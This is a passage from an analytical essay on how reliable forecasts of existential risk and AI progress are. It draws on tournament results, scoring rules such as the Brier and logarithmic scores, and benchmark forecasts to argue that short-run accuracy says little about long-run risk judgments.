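In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about the long run, especially about AI. The two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's mind much.

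Short-run accuracy did not show which side to believe. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on them. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-run risks.

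That result shows that the accurate forecasters weren't noticeably more optimistic or pessimistic than the rest, so their record supports neither side. It doesn't show that they are no better at judging long-run risks. The test was also weak. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. If many of the 38 questions rewarded such rules, the scores would not have separated good forecasters from lucky ones well, and that alone would push any correlation towards zero.

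*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* concludes that the tournament's long-range answers read "more like opinion polls" than predictions. That is too sweeping for subjects like the spread of nuclear weapons, where some long-range forecasts proved informative. But it is a fair description of the answers about extinction, because there is no evidence yet for preferring one over another.

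### Whether the scored questions are a special selection

A question can be scored soon only if it has a near deadline, exact wording and a public source that will settle it. Such questions usually come with plenty of past data. Half of the ForecastBench questions in the count mentioned earlier come from one conflict database, and only about 4% concern science and technology. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that doing well on current benchmarks leads to good forecasting in general.

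*The near-term potential of AI forecasting*, which supports building AI forecasters for the public, says that valuable questions tend to be hard and need something closer to a research project than the few hours of work behind most public forecasts.

The Brier score narrows the selection further because it gives little credit for skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions on events that happen half the time and 50 on events that happen 5% of the time.

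| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Knows only the two base rates | 0.149 |
| Predicts every rare event perfectly, knows only the base rate for the rest | 0.125 |
| Knows only the base rate for rare events, is fairly good on the rest | 0.099 |

Perfect foresight about rare events improves a forecaster's score half as much as moderate skill on other questions. Yet many questions that cannot be scored, such as those about extinction or nuclear war, concern events that most forecasters consider unlikely. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 3%. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by less than 0.001, although the thirtyfold disagreement could decide how much a government spends on prevention.

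Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such risks. If the catastrophe happened, the first forecaster's penalty would be about 6.9 and the second's about 3.5. This score penalizes ignoring a disaster more heavily, but someone has to survive the disaster to score the forecasts, and in years without one the two forecasters remain hard to tell apart.

Supporters can reply that skewed data don't always prevent a skill from carrying over. Paleka and colleagues themselves mention ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with unusually many dog breeds. Models trained on it still learned visual features that were useful for other pictures. But engineers found this out by testing the models on those pictures, and nobody can run the same test on questions that cannot be scored.

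A more promising reply is to widen the selection. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes a new generation of tournaments on threats to humanity that would still hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy. Organisers could ask about events due by 2030 that would make a catastrophe by 2100 more or less likely. This works if people who disagree about the risk by 2100 can agree beforehand on which earlier events would support each side. Otherwise, each side can explain away its wrong forecasts.

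### What training on outcomes rewards

If training improved a forecaster's reasoning in general, there would be more reason to trust it on questions that cannot be scored. In the results described earlier, calibration improved on science questions, but some forecasts contradicted each other more. Paleka and colleagues raise a problem specific to long-range questions. Developers can train a model on questions in date order to avoid revealing later events. But by the time the model reaches a question, it has just learned about the events before it, so it only practises predicting a short way ahead.

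Questions about strategy or values have no outcomes to train on. A model could get better at forecasting inflation and elections without improving its arguments about strategy, and its forecasting score would not show the difference. Supporters can answer that a developer doesn't need outcomes for every subject if the model is learning a general habit, such as looking for evidence against its first guess. That is possible, but experiments so far haven't shown it.

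Another answer is to ask for the reasons and judge those. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often more valuable than their final numbers, and that most of that value is wasted. The post promotes FutureSearch, whose product supplies such reasons, but people with no stake in the product want them too. In Telling the Future, de Neufville writes that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for the same explanations on behalf of the public.

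Reasons can partly make up for the missing score, because a reader can check whether the cited facts are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. In the forecast about colds, FutureSearch's system cited the failure of decades of work on vaccines and the lack of a routine count of colds in the United States. A reader can verify both facts in an afternoon. It is harder to judge how far they should lower the probability, and the forecasting score was supposed to measure that judgment.

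### Forecasts of AI progress as a test

Forecasts about AI partly test whether forecasting skill carries over between subjects, because these questions can be scored and forecasters built their reputations mostly on elections, wars and economic data. The table shows the probabilities that participants in the 2022 tournament gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
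|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters did worst here despite having the strongest general record. Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations from people in the field.

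Some attribute the misses to a single piece of bad luck. Even a well-calibrated forecaster misses sometimes, and all AI results depend on the same underlying progress, so one surprise produces many misses. The size of the failure depends heavily on how closely the results were linked. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If one common cause decided them all, the chance could be as high as 1 in 43 (2.3%). On this view, forecasts of AI should become about as reliable as other forecasts once the run of surprises ends.

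Others think the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from a base rate and adjust it a little for present circumstances, while people who reason from one big idea normally do worse. But in AI, people who relied on the idea that models keep improving predictably as developers add computing power and data did better than those who started from historical base rates.

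A single surprise does not easily explain why the misses continued. According to the blog, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, after all the results in the table were known, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a few famous open problems in mathematics) that year. The blog counts this as another miss.

But forecasters can predict AI progress well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the scores at the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On the security test Cybench, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The forecasters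 expected big gains and were roughly right, though all three medians were too low, two of them by a wide margin.

Forecasters don't always expect too little change, since those in the tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups expected too much progress in this field and too little in one that moved fast, as would happen if they couldn't tell beforehand which technology would take off.

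On balance, the evidence favours a failure of method over one unlucky run, though the failure is narrower than the blog describes. Base rates seem to work for AI a year ahead, when forecasters can see the latest scores, but not over several years. Knowledge of the subject also mattered more than a general forecasting record, as it did with nuclear weapons. The experts and superforecasters tied overall, but only the experts gave the AI results a reasonable chance.

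This is a problem for anyone who wants AI forecasters to advise on AI policy. Astral Codex Ten would like to ask them which strategies most reduce the risk of extinction, but worries that whatever caused the misses also affects their answers. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that instructing a system to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. Asking it to forecast a policy's effects if superintelligence arrives by 2030 requires conditional forecasting, another weak point.

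Alexander defends his rejection of the 1% and 2.2% forecasts for an AI treaty partly by noting that AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. That argument applies to only part of the question. Whether Washington and Beijing will sign an agreement with intrusive checks is an ordinary geopolitical question, and these systems have a good record on such questions. But how frightened both governments will be by 2030 depends on how fast AI advances, which these systems have a poor record of predicting. A more useful forecast would give separate probabilities of a treaty under slow and fast AI progress.

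The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the experts' Brier score will be about 0.83 and the superforecasters' about 0.98, so the experts will do somewhat better but both groups will score badly. If he hasn't, their scores will barely differ, since both thought it unlikely.
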